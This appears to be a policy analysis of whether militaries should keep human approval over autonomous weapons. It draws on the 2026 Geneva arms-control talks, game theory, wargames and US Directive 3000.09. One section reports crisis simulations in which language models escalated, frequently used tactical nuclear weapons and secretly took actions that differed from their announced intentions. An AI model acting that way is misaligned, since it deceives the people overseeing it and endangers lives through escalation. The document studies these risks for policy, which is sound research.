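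The analyst would also have read the April doctrine's warning that the joint force may need completely autonomous systems. In September, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that Trump had signed a memorandum in June ordering an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and that the government had not yet published the new version. The same report described American diplomats cutting human review from a UN text. According to Bot Mutiny, *The Guardian* cites media investigations which found that the US military aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Giving each decision half an hour of review would require 500 reviewers working at once, so a suspicious analyst might assume that there would be no real review.

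None of this shows that people in the American forces have stopped approving strikes. The new command supplies equipment, and its announcement did not specify who would approve an attack. The revised directive could tighten some rules and loosen others. An American official who expects Admiral Cooper's promise of human approval to reassure Beijing has to give similar Chinese statements similar weight. If the official discounts Chinese statements, Chinese planners may reasonably discount American ones.

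If a US planner cites Chinese writings to justify more autonomy, a Chinese planner can then cite the American programme to do the same. Both may believe they are responding to a rival that has already dropped its limits, though neither has seen a weapon that proves it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. They met in Geneva from November 16 to consider whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons.

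Diplomats had already argued over the draft's content in September. On the last day of that month's expert talks, the US and Russian delegations, each with around ten lawyers, spent about 15 hours changing the draft behind closed doors, according to The Insider, citing *The Washington Post*. They removed a clause on ethical considerations and a provision that Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* describes as requiring a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

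Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to finish negotiating binding rules within a year. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had called for the same timetable (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference's chair offered two years to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press.

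The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Washington proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Accounts differ on the positions of Britain, France and Germany. A Human Rights Watch official told Reuters that they wanted to leave the legal status open, while *The Guardian* said they favoured a non-binding agreement, as did South Korea, Japan and Türkiye.

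Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording weakened over the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, blames both powers. But diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia stalled on purpose while the Americans looked for a compromise.

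The states agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus within two years. The expert group may recommend its legal status, including making it a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. But any state can block it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, so the consensus rule lets a small minority block what a large majority supports.

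### Why opposing a treaty does not prove abandonment

A government can keep people in charge of its weapons and still refuse to promise this in a treaty. It may doubt that anyone could verify a rival's compliance, or fear that a broad definition would cover the automatic guns on its ships. Some governments also want to remain free to give up human control in a future war. The United States refused to join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet over the next two decades its forces are known to have used only one such munition, in Afghanistan in 2002.

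The deletion of the clause on human review is somewhat stronger evidence than general opposition, because the clause concerns the constraint in dispute. The deletion shows that the United States and Russia did not want that duty in an international text, even a non-binding one. Either country may still require human review through a national rule or an unwritten practice.

Support for a treaty doesn't prove restraint either. In 2018 China told the UN expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other conditions, could not be stopped once started and could develop beyond what people expected. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban and still keep almost everything it might build.

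### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. US analysts knew that the Soviet Union had tested such a missile, and they estimated how many it could build if it tried hard. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the presidential election of 1960.

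The United States was in fact ahead. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September, after satellites had photographed more of the Soviet Union, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25. Historians now estimate that about four were ready.

The analysts had inferred what the Soviet military had deployed from boasts and from what Soviet industry could produce. People make the same mistake about AI when they conclude from a Chinese article and a contract notice that a force fights without human approval. Parades can also mislead. American fears of an earlier "bomber gap" grew after a 1955 Moscow air show where the same bombers reportedly flew past more than once.

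Satellites ended the argument over the missile gap because missiles need large launch sites. No comparable tool exists for checking a setting in a drone's software, so a false belief about how autonomous a rival's weapons are could last much longer than the belief in the missile gap did.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Trusting a rival can be just as mistaken. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

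In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. US intelligence suspected a leak, but some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

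A planner who worries about hidden autonomy can fairly cite this case. Software is even easier to hide than a laboratory, and civilian companies write much of the code a military would need. A rival could sign a treaty, show its approval screens to visitors and keep another version of the software for war. The lack of public evidence against China does not rule this out.

Suspicion alone could not show what Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, was doing, and it would have been just as strong against a country that was complying. The decisive evidence came from people with direct knowledge of the programme. A secret version of the software known to only a few engineers might stay hidden as long as Biopreparat did, but an automatic mode that thousands of drone crews had to practise with would be much harder to conceal, because any crew member might be captured, defect or talk.

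## Deciding how to answer a rival that drops its constraints

A military sometimes has to follow a rival that stops requiring human approval for a certain weapon, but good evidence of the rival's decision is not enough to show that it must. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions faster (quoted by Rodriguez in introducing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Paul Scharre). The usual answer is that the United States would have to follow.

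A rival's decision to drop its constraints is sometimes irrelevant. A ship facing fast missiles needs an automatic gun whether or not the enemy's ships have them too. The decision matters only if it lets the rival do something to the planner's forces that it could not do before.

### Four numbers and four games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple test. Two militaries each decide whether to keep or drop the same constraint, and four numbers describe what is at stake:

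- g is the gain from dropping it alone.
- h is the loss from being the only side that keeps it.
- c is each dropper's own cost, such as friendly fire or lost allied cooperation.
- e is the extra cost to each side if both drop it, mainly from fighting that escalates further than either wanted.

The planner's result, compared with both sides keeping the constraint, is then:

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
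|---|---|---|
| **Planner keeps** | 0 | −h |
| **Planner drops** | g − c | −c − e |

If the rival keeps its constraint, dropping ours is better when g − c > 0, that is, when g > c. If the rival has dropped its constraint, dropping ours is better when −c − e > −h, that is, when h > c + e. The gain from going first, g, does not appear in the second condition. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) asked on behalf of the US Air Force whether self-restraint would put the United States at a disadvantage if its adversaries refused to match it. That disadvantage is h, and a planner has to compare it with c + e before deciding whether to drop the constraint.

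Each condition can be true or false, which gives four cases. The numbers below are invented to illustrate them.

| Case | g, h, c, e | Lone dropper | Lone keeper | Both drop | Best choice if rival keeps | Best choice if rival drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10, 10, 3, 2 | 7 | −10 | −5 | Drop | Drop |
| Chicken | 10, 10, 6, 7 | 4 | −10 | −13 | Drop | Keep |
| Keeping always better | 5, 5, 6, 2 | −1 | −5 | −8 | Keep | Keep |
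| Stag hunt | 5, 12, 6, 2 | −1 | −12 | −8 | Keep | Drop |

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each military does better by dropping its constraints, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them and lose 5, although they would have lost nothing if both had kept them. This is the only case that matches the usual argument that a race forces each side to drop its constraints.

In **chicken**, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A military in this game gains 4 by dropping its constraint first. But once its rival has dropped its own, the military loses 10 by keeping the constraint and 13 by dropping it, so the rival's move is a reason to keep it. A driver can gain an advantage by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. A software setting is a poor way to commit like this because the rival can't see it, and both sides may commit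 without knowing that the other has.

In the third case, **keeping is always better**, even for a military whose rival cheats. For example, experts in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused them or agreed and then broke them, according to Breaking Defense. The rules were meant to avoid dangerous incidents that might inflame tensions (CNAS 2024). Rules for peacetime encounters probably have a low h, so the experts' conclusion does not automatically extend to approving shots in battle.

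In a **stag hunt**, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, and each is tempted to chase a hare if he doubts the other. Similarly, neither military wants to drop its constraint first, because that would leave it worse off by 1, but each would drop it if it believed the other had, because losing 8 is better than losing 12.

The two sides can also have different payoffs. Suppose the rival has those of the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it has no allies to lose, while the planner has those of the third case. The rival gains 7 by dropping its constraint. The planner loses 5 if it keeps its own constraint and 8 if it copies the rival, so a step that helped the rival can still be a mistake for the planner.

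### When better knowledge of the rival changes the decision

A planner rarely knows for certain what the rival has done. If p is the probability that the rival has dropped its constraint, dropping is better on average when

(g − c) + p(h − g − e) > 0

In the prisoner's dilemma the left side is 7 − 2p, which is positive for any p, so the planner should drop the constraints. In the third case it is always negative, so the planner should keep them. Intelligence about the rival makes no difference in either case. In chicken the left side is 4 − 7p, so the planner should drop the constraints only if p is below 57%. In the stag hunt it is −1 + 5p, so the planner should drop them only if p is above 20%.

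Assurance matters most in the stag hunt, because both sides would keep their constraints if each trusted the other to do so, but a little suspicion is enough to prevent this. In the previous section's example, a rival's opposition to a treaty raised from 20% to 24% an analyst's estimate of the chance that the rival had dropped its constraint. Here, that weak evidence would lead the planner to drop its own. If the rival had actually kept its constraint, it might discover the planner's change and do the same, and each side would lose 8 because of a mistaken belief.

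Some experimental evidence suggests that people act more forcefully when they don't know how much a rival's military uses AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers told one group how far a fictional nuclear rival had built AI into its forces and told the other that this was unknown, but kept everything else the same. When the rival launched widespread conventional strikes in the third round, the group that did not know argued for "escalating to de-escalate" and chose a significantly stronger conventional response.

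The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, in which parts of the rival's forces they attacked, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. One of the six comparisons therefore showed a clear difference. If AI knowledge had no effect, and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The result is a reason to take assurance seriously, but it does not prove that assurance has an effect.

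Assurance about AI is also hard to provide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. CSIS recommends that rivals discuss how automated networks affect escalation before a crisis. Such talks require little from either side and may lower p, but they can't bring it close to zero on their own.

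### How two automated forces might escalate

The value of e often determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, and nobody has measured it in war. Scharre compares the danger to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% and recovered much of the loss within minutes. US regulators traced the crash to a large automated sale of futures contracts in a volatile market. High-speed trading programs then passed the contracts among themselves, trading about 27,000 in 14 seconds. Prices began to recover after the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.

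Scharre warns of a "flash war" in which automated forces react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. In an article that CNAS (2018) excerpts, he notes that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. Nor can anyone cancel a missile strike, as exchanges cancelled many trades after the 2010 flash crash. But most fighting cannot accelerate as trading did, because missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of them, though cyberattacks come closer.

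Whether an exchange of fire grows depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose each side's software fires an average of 1.5 shots for every shot it receives. Each round of reply and counter-reply then multiplies the fire by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so one shot grows to about 58 after five rounds, or 200 seconds if each reply takes 20 seconds. If one side instead fires only 0.6 shots for every shot it receives, while the other still fires 1.5, each round multiplies the fire by 0.9 and the exchange dies out.

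One side can therefore stop this kind of spiral without the other's agreement by requiring a person to approve any attack on the enemy's launchers. It could still let its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, because shooting down a missile gives the other side's software nothing new to respond to. So e is probably close to zero for ship defence, but it could be very large for software that strikes back at bases.

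Burgess Laird describes slower routes to escalation in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), published by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. A state that fears a sudden machine-speed attack may strike first, and leaders may run out of time for diplomacy once fighting starts. Software that exploits every opening might also attack during a pause that a person could recognise as an offer to talk. Laird worries most that Russia would mistake a conventional attack for an attempt to disarm it, because its air defences, command networks and warning radars often also serve its nuclear forces. He imagines NATO drone swarms attacking such sites in Kaliningrad to repel a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. Moscow might then feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them.

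Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center judged that the United States was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of predicting what advanced AI models will do. If they are right, American leaders would treat that crisis as one where c + e exceeds h.

### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

The best-known wargame on the subject appears in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all of them had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published a summary of the moves:

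1. The United States and Japan held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic. China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not work out why, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
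5. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew, and declared victory.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage", and that it became a different game after the first deaths.

The listed moves give clearer evidence of two other causes. The Americans did not understand an action that software had recommended, and both sides found it easier to attack machines than people. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* likewise argues that leaders may be more willing to escalate when no crew is at risk, and that countries have not agreed on what an attack on an uncrewed system means. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, for example, it called the drone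 a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. RAND's later *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the effect of uncrewed forces on leaders' willingness to use lethal force as still unclear.

The game also provides evidence about h. The American and Japanese players left more decisions to people, which made them less likely to escalate but let China decide when the conflict would escalate. A supporter of the race argument can fairly point out that the side with more human control eventually retreated.

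Neither finding gives a number for e or h. RAND called its report exploratory, and other players might have acted differently. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most analytical wargames have too few runs and control games to separate one cause from another. To measure e, researchers would have to play the same crisis many times with approval steps on both sides, on one side and on neither. The organisers of the CSIS games assigned players at random but scripted the rival's moves, so two sides could not provoke each other.

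### Crisis simulations with language models

Language models can play thousands of turns cheaply, so researchers can run repeated trials. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) was one of the first such studies. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for different countries, with options from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five initially escalated by a statistically significant amount, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common overall, and nuclear or other violent escalation was rare but occurred with most of the models. The models tested are now far out of date.

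*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared AI models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. According to a summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed with the scenario's wording.

Payne then ran a larger nuclear crisis game, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other and copies of themselves in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Every turn, each model forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

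Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines had a large effect on who won. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
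| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted accordingly when it had no deadline, and its opponents escalated because they expected it to hold back. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that developers should test models with and without time pressure. He acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

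This is some evidence that h can be large, since the restrained player lost every time. But the games were scored on territory and knockouts, and a knockout by nuclear strike counted as a win. A government that cared about surviving the aftermath would score them differently, which would make h look smaller and e larger.

Accidents provide the most direct evidence about e. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened when GPT-5.2 chose an extreme step and an accident escalated it further. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

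More recent studies have tried other designs. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) criticises open-ended simulations because real crisis exercises give players fixed roles and limited options. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines models' written reasoning for motives such as wanting to strike first, without claiming that the models behave like states. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios about proliferation and arms control.

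None of the published results described here compares a force that requires human approval with one that does not. The models also played national leaders, while most proposals to drop a constraint concern weapons or targeting staffs. The simulations are a good reason not to give a language model control of a crisis, but a planner can't use them to determine e for an interceptor drone.

### Responses other than imitation

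A planner who compares only keeping and dropping the constraint overlooks other ways to reduce h. A countermeasure that costs k and lowers h to h′ is better than copying the rival when k + h′ < c + e. In the prisoner's dilemma example, copying the rival leaves the planner at −5. If decoys and extra interceptors cost 1 and cut h from 10 to 3, the planner ends at −4 and still has the constraint. If they also cut the rival's gain from 10 to 2, the rival gives up 3 to gain 2 and would do better to restore its own constraint.

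**Decoys** exploit the rival's reliance on software. If 40 drones choose at random among 10 launchers and 30 identical-looking decoys, about ten will attack a real launcher. To do the same damage, the rival needs four times as many drones, better software, or a return to having people check the targets.

**Dispersal** limits what a fast attack can destroy. If 24 aircraft are split evenly between two bases, a strike that destroys one base before anyone reacts destroys 12 aircraft. With eight bases, it destroys three. Moving often also helps. Suppose automation lets the rival hit a launcher ten minutes after spotting it. A launcher that stays 30 minutes in each place will still be there in two cases out of three, while one that moves every 12 minutes will be there in one case out of six. But dispersal means guarding more sites, and frequent movement leaves the launcher less time to do its job.

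**More interceptors** can compensate for the time an approval step takes. If the step leaves time for only one round of fire, the officer can approve two interceptors together. If each has a 70% chance of success and they fail independently, the chance of stopping the missile rises to 91%. Larger numbers can also offset better software in an attack. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 cheap drones beat a force of individually better ones. Frederick Lanchester's square law, a simple combat model from the First World War, defines a force's strength as its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If automation makes each of the rival's drones 50% more effective, a force with 22% more drones can match it (√1.5 ≈ 1.22). The law assumes that every drone can reach every opponent, which is seldom true over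 a wide front.

**Attacking the rival's sensors** by jamming, deception or force can remove the advantage of faster decisions. In the CSIS games, players who knew how much AI the rival used preferred to attack the systems that processed its data and supported its decisions, and discussed feeding them false information. Players who did not know preferred to attack its weapons. Some worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data.

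Confusing an attack drone's camera carries little risk of a wider war. Blinding a nuclear power's warning radars could cause the panic Laird describes, and that danger may outweigh the benefit of countering the rival's advantage. Laird also expected Russia to answer American autonomous weapons mainly with nuclear and hypersonic weapons instead of copying them. Russia has since tried autonomous drones as well, but a planner considering whether to drop a constraint should still allow for a response more dangerous than imitation.

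## Testing whether a commander can still predict and control the system

When a military drops a constraint, its own commanders may no longer know what their weapons will do. They may then keep those weapons far from friendly troops or leave them switched off, and so get no benefit from their speed.

### Why commanders want weapons that do what they ordered

Commanders are responsible for an attack, whoever or whatever carried it out. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

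Ramos argues that people should keep making lethal decisions in ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He admits that software comparing his sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction that day. His strongest claim, that AI can never replace human judgement in close combat, doesn't follow from a case in which human judgement failed. The case better supports a narrower point about responsibility, because Ramos knew what he had decided and why, which let his superiors start correcting the mistake immediately.

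Commanders also have to fit each weapon into a plan with other units. Suppose an attack works only if five units all do what the plan expects, and each does so 98% of the time. All five then do so about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If one unit is replaced by a group of drones that behaves as expected only 80% of the time, the figure falls to 74%. The drones would have to be much better than the unit they replaced to make up for this.

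Finally, a commander may need to stop an attack because a ceasefire has begun or friendly troops have entered the area. The damage done before the halt depends on the weapon's pace:

attacks before the halt = attacks per minute × minutes needed to notice, decide and send the order

If drones attack six targets a minute, and the crew needs 60 seconds to notice an error, 20 to decide and 10 to send the order, the drones make nine more attacks before they stop. If the software needs new permission after every three attacks, they make at most three. When jamming cuts the link, the order never arrives, so only a limit set before launch can stop them.

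This delay would matter more under the Pentagon's April targeting doctrine. NDTV reports that the doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors a system can do little to control it except halt it.

### Delegating to a lieutenant and delegating to software

Commanders already leave many decisions to their subordinates. Under what the US Army calls mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result he wants, and they decide how to achieve it. He accepts that he won't know exactly what each lieutenant will do. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why software should have to be more predictable than a young officer in combat.

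A lieutenant understands what an order is for. If he is ordered to hold a bridge so that a column can cross by noon, and he learns that the column has turned back, he will call his commander or change his plan. A drone ordered to destroy vehicles near the bridge will carry on unless someone foresaw the change and wrote it into the software. Newer AI models can respond to a written statement of purpose, but it is hard to test whether they will apply it sensibly in a situation nobody anticipated.

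The commander has also watched the lieutenant work for months and knows where he is weak. A software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight, and experience with the old version may then mislead the commander. The lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish him if he commits a crime. A language model may also refuse, but its developer decided in training what it would refuse, and no court can punish the model.

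Copies of the same software also share their mistakes. Suppose each of 100 lieutenants independently has a 1% chance per battle of mistaking a friendly column for the enemy. On average one of them makes the mistake, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that 100 drones run the same software, which has a 1% chance per battle of misreading a friendly vehicle's new camouflage. The average is still one mistaken attack per battle, but in 99 battles out of 100 no drone makes the mistake, and in the remaining one all 100 may attack friendly troops. A commander can plan for scattered errors by keeping a reserve, but a reserve running the same software would make the same mistake.

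The comparison with mission command works better when the task is narrow. A ship's gun can do its job without understanding the purpose of the voyage, and the captain can learn in advance what it will fire at.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this was the first major update since 2012. Its central rule is that designers must build each weapon so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

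The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and anyone who wants to remove it for that reason has misread it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the rule does not mean a human in the loop. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The service also notes in a separate primer, *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

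The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify the term. Some vagueness is useful, because a ship's gun and a drone over a city need different amounts of human judgement. But it also allows two officials to approve very different designs under the same rule.

Other requirements are more concrete:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
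- Its controls must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off.
- Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- The people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive also accounts for the risk of doing nothing. It defines the goal as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, and rules out minimising risk by never firing.

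Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Choosing only a model of tank is not enough, and the chair of the UN talks drew the same distinction in September. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. The same missile could therefore fall into a different category if crews fired it into a crowded area.

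The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A targeting aid such as Maven probably falls outside it because it is not a weapon, even though it may influence more strikes than any autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors, target selection and the decision to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

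### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials, twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
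| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Tests and training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed performance and shown that engineers can quickly correct the software |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The exemptions cover most cases in which a weapon must respond within seconds. Supervised weapons need no senior approval if they fire at objects, not people, to protect a crewed ship or occupied base against sudden or massed attacks. The same applies to supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming, are also exempt.

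Abolishing the senior review wouldn't help a commander facing the fast missile in the earlier example, because an automatic gun that defends the ship doesn't need that review. The review mainly affects weapons that go out and look for targets, or that attack people. If the gun's owners wanted it to fire at people on shore by itself, they would need senior approval first.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings take it outside the original approval. This matters for weapons whose software changes every few weeks, as it does for many drones in Ukraine.

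### How many tests are enough

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but gives no number. Suppose a commander wants to be 95% sure that a drone picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. If each test is independent, testers need about 3,000 tests without an error, because a drone with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing that many by luck. If one error occurs, they need more than 4,700 tests in total.

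An army can't fly 3,000 realistic attacks for every update. Simulations help, but only with situations that their designers thought of, and an enemy will look for others. In a letter about the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. Testers can learn little about how a weapon would respond to such an attack unless they try to deceive it in the same way.

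The office that oversees operational testing has also shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the cuts and reorganisation had affected oversight of 173 weapon programmes, Legis1 reports. With 30 positions, each person would cover nearly six of those programmes, compared with about 1.4 before.

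### The ten AI projects that the GAO examined

In October 2026 the GAO published a separate study of ten Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the results. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping commanders make decisions. The GAO surveyed one official from each:

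- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles from 2021 that include testing and real-time monitoring.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

The six who identified risks are the least worrying, since a team should look for risks and find them before soldiers do. The three who did not know about monitoring are a greater concern for commanders. A system can become less reliable as the enemy adapts, and without monitoring the first sign may be a mistaken strike.

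Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65% of all projects. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets were guidance in a memo, not formal instructions.

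Staffing is a clearer sign of priorities. The division that helps teams apply the tenets had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to deal with the understaffing and clarify the oversight office's duties, but had done neither by October 22.

Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He may be right about software that schedules repairs. But an imperfectly aligned weapon can attack something its commander did not intend it to, so anyone who proposes accepting more misalignment in weapons should estimate how many such attacks will follow.

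### An overdue update and an unfinished law

President Trump's order of June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, 2026. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it may have issued one privately, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. A law passed in 2023 requires it to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so some legislators should find out even if the public does not.

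The order does not clearly point towards fewer constraints. It calls for faster adoption of AI but keeps commanders accountable at every level. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the goal as systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Some military leaders have also urged caution. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a special forces conference in Florida that troops had to be very careful about how they used AI in lethal operations.

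Congress may put some of the directive's rules into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would also require that:

- people can supervise each system, stop it and take manual control;
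- each system keeps records of its target-selection data and logic;
- the department follows the existing senior review by law;
- the department keeps a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- no autonomous system or AI decides to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

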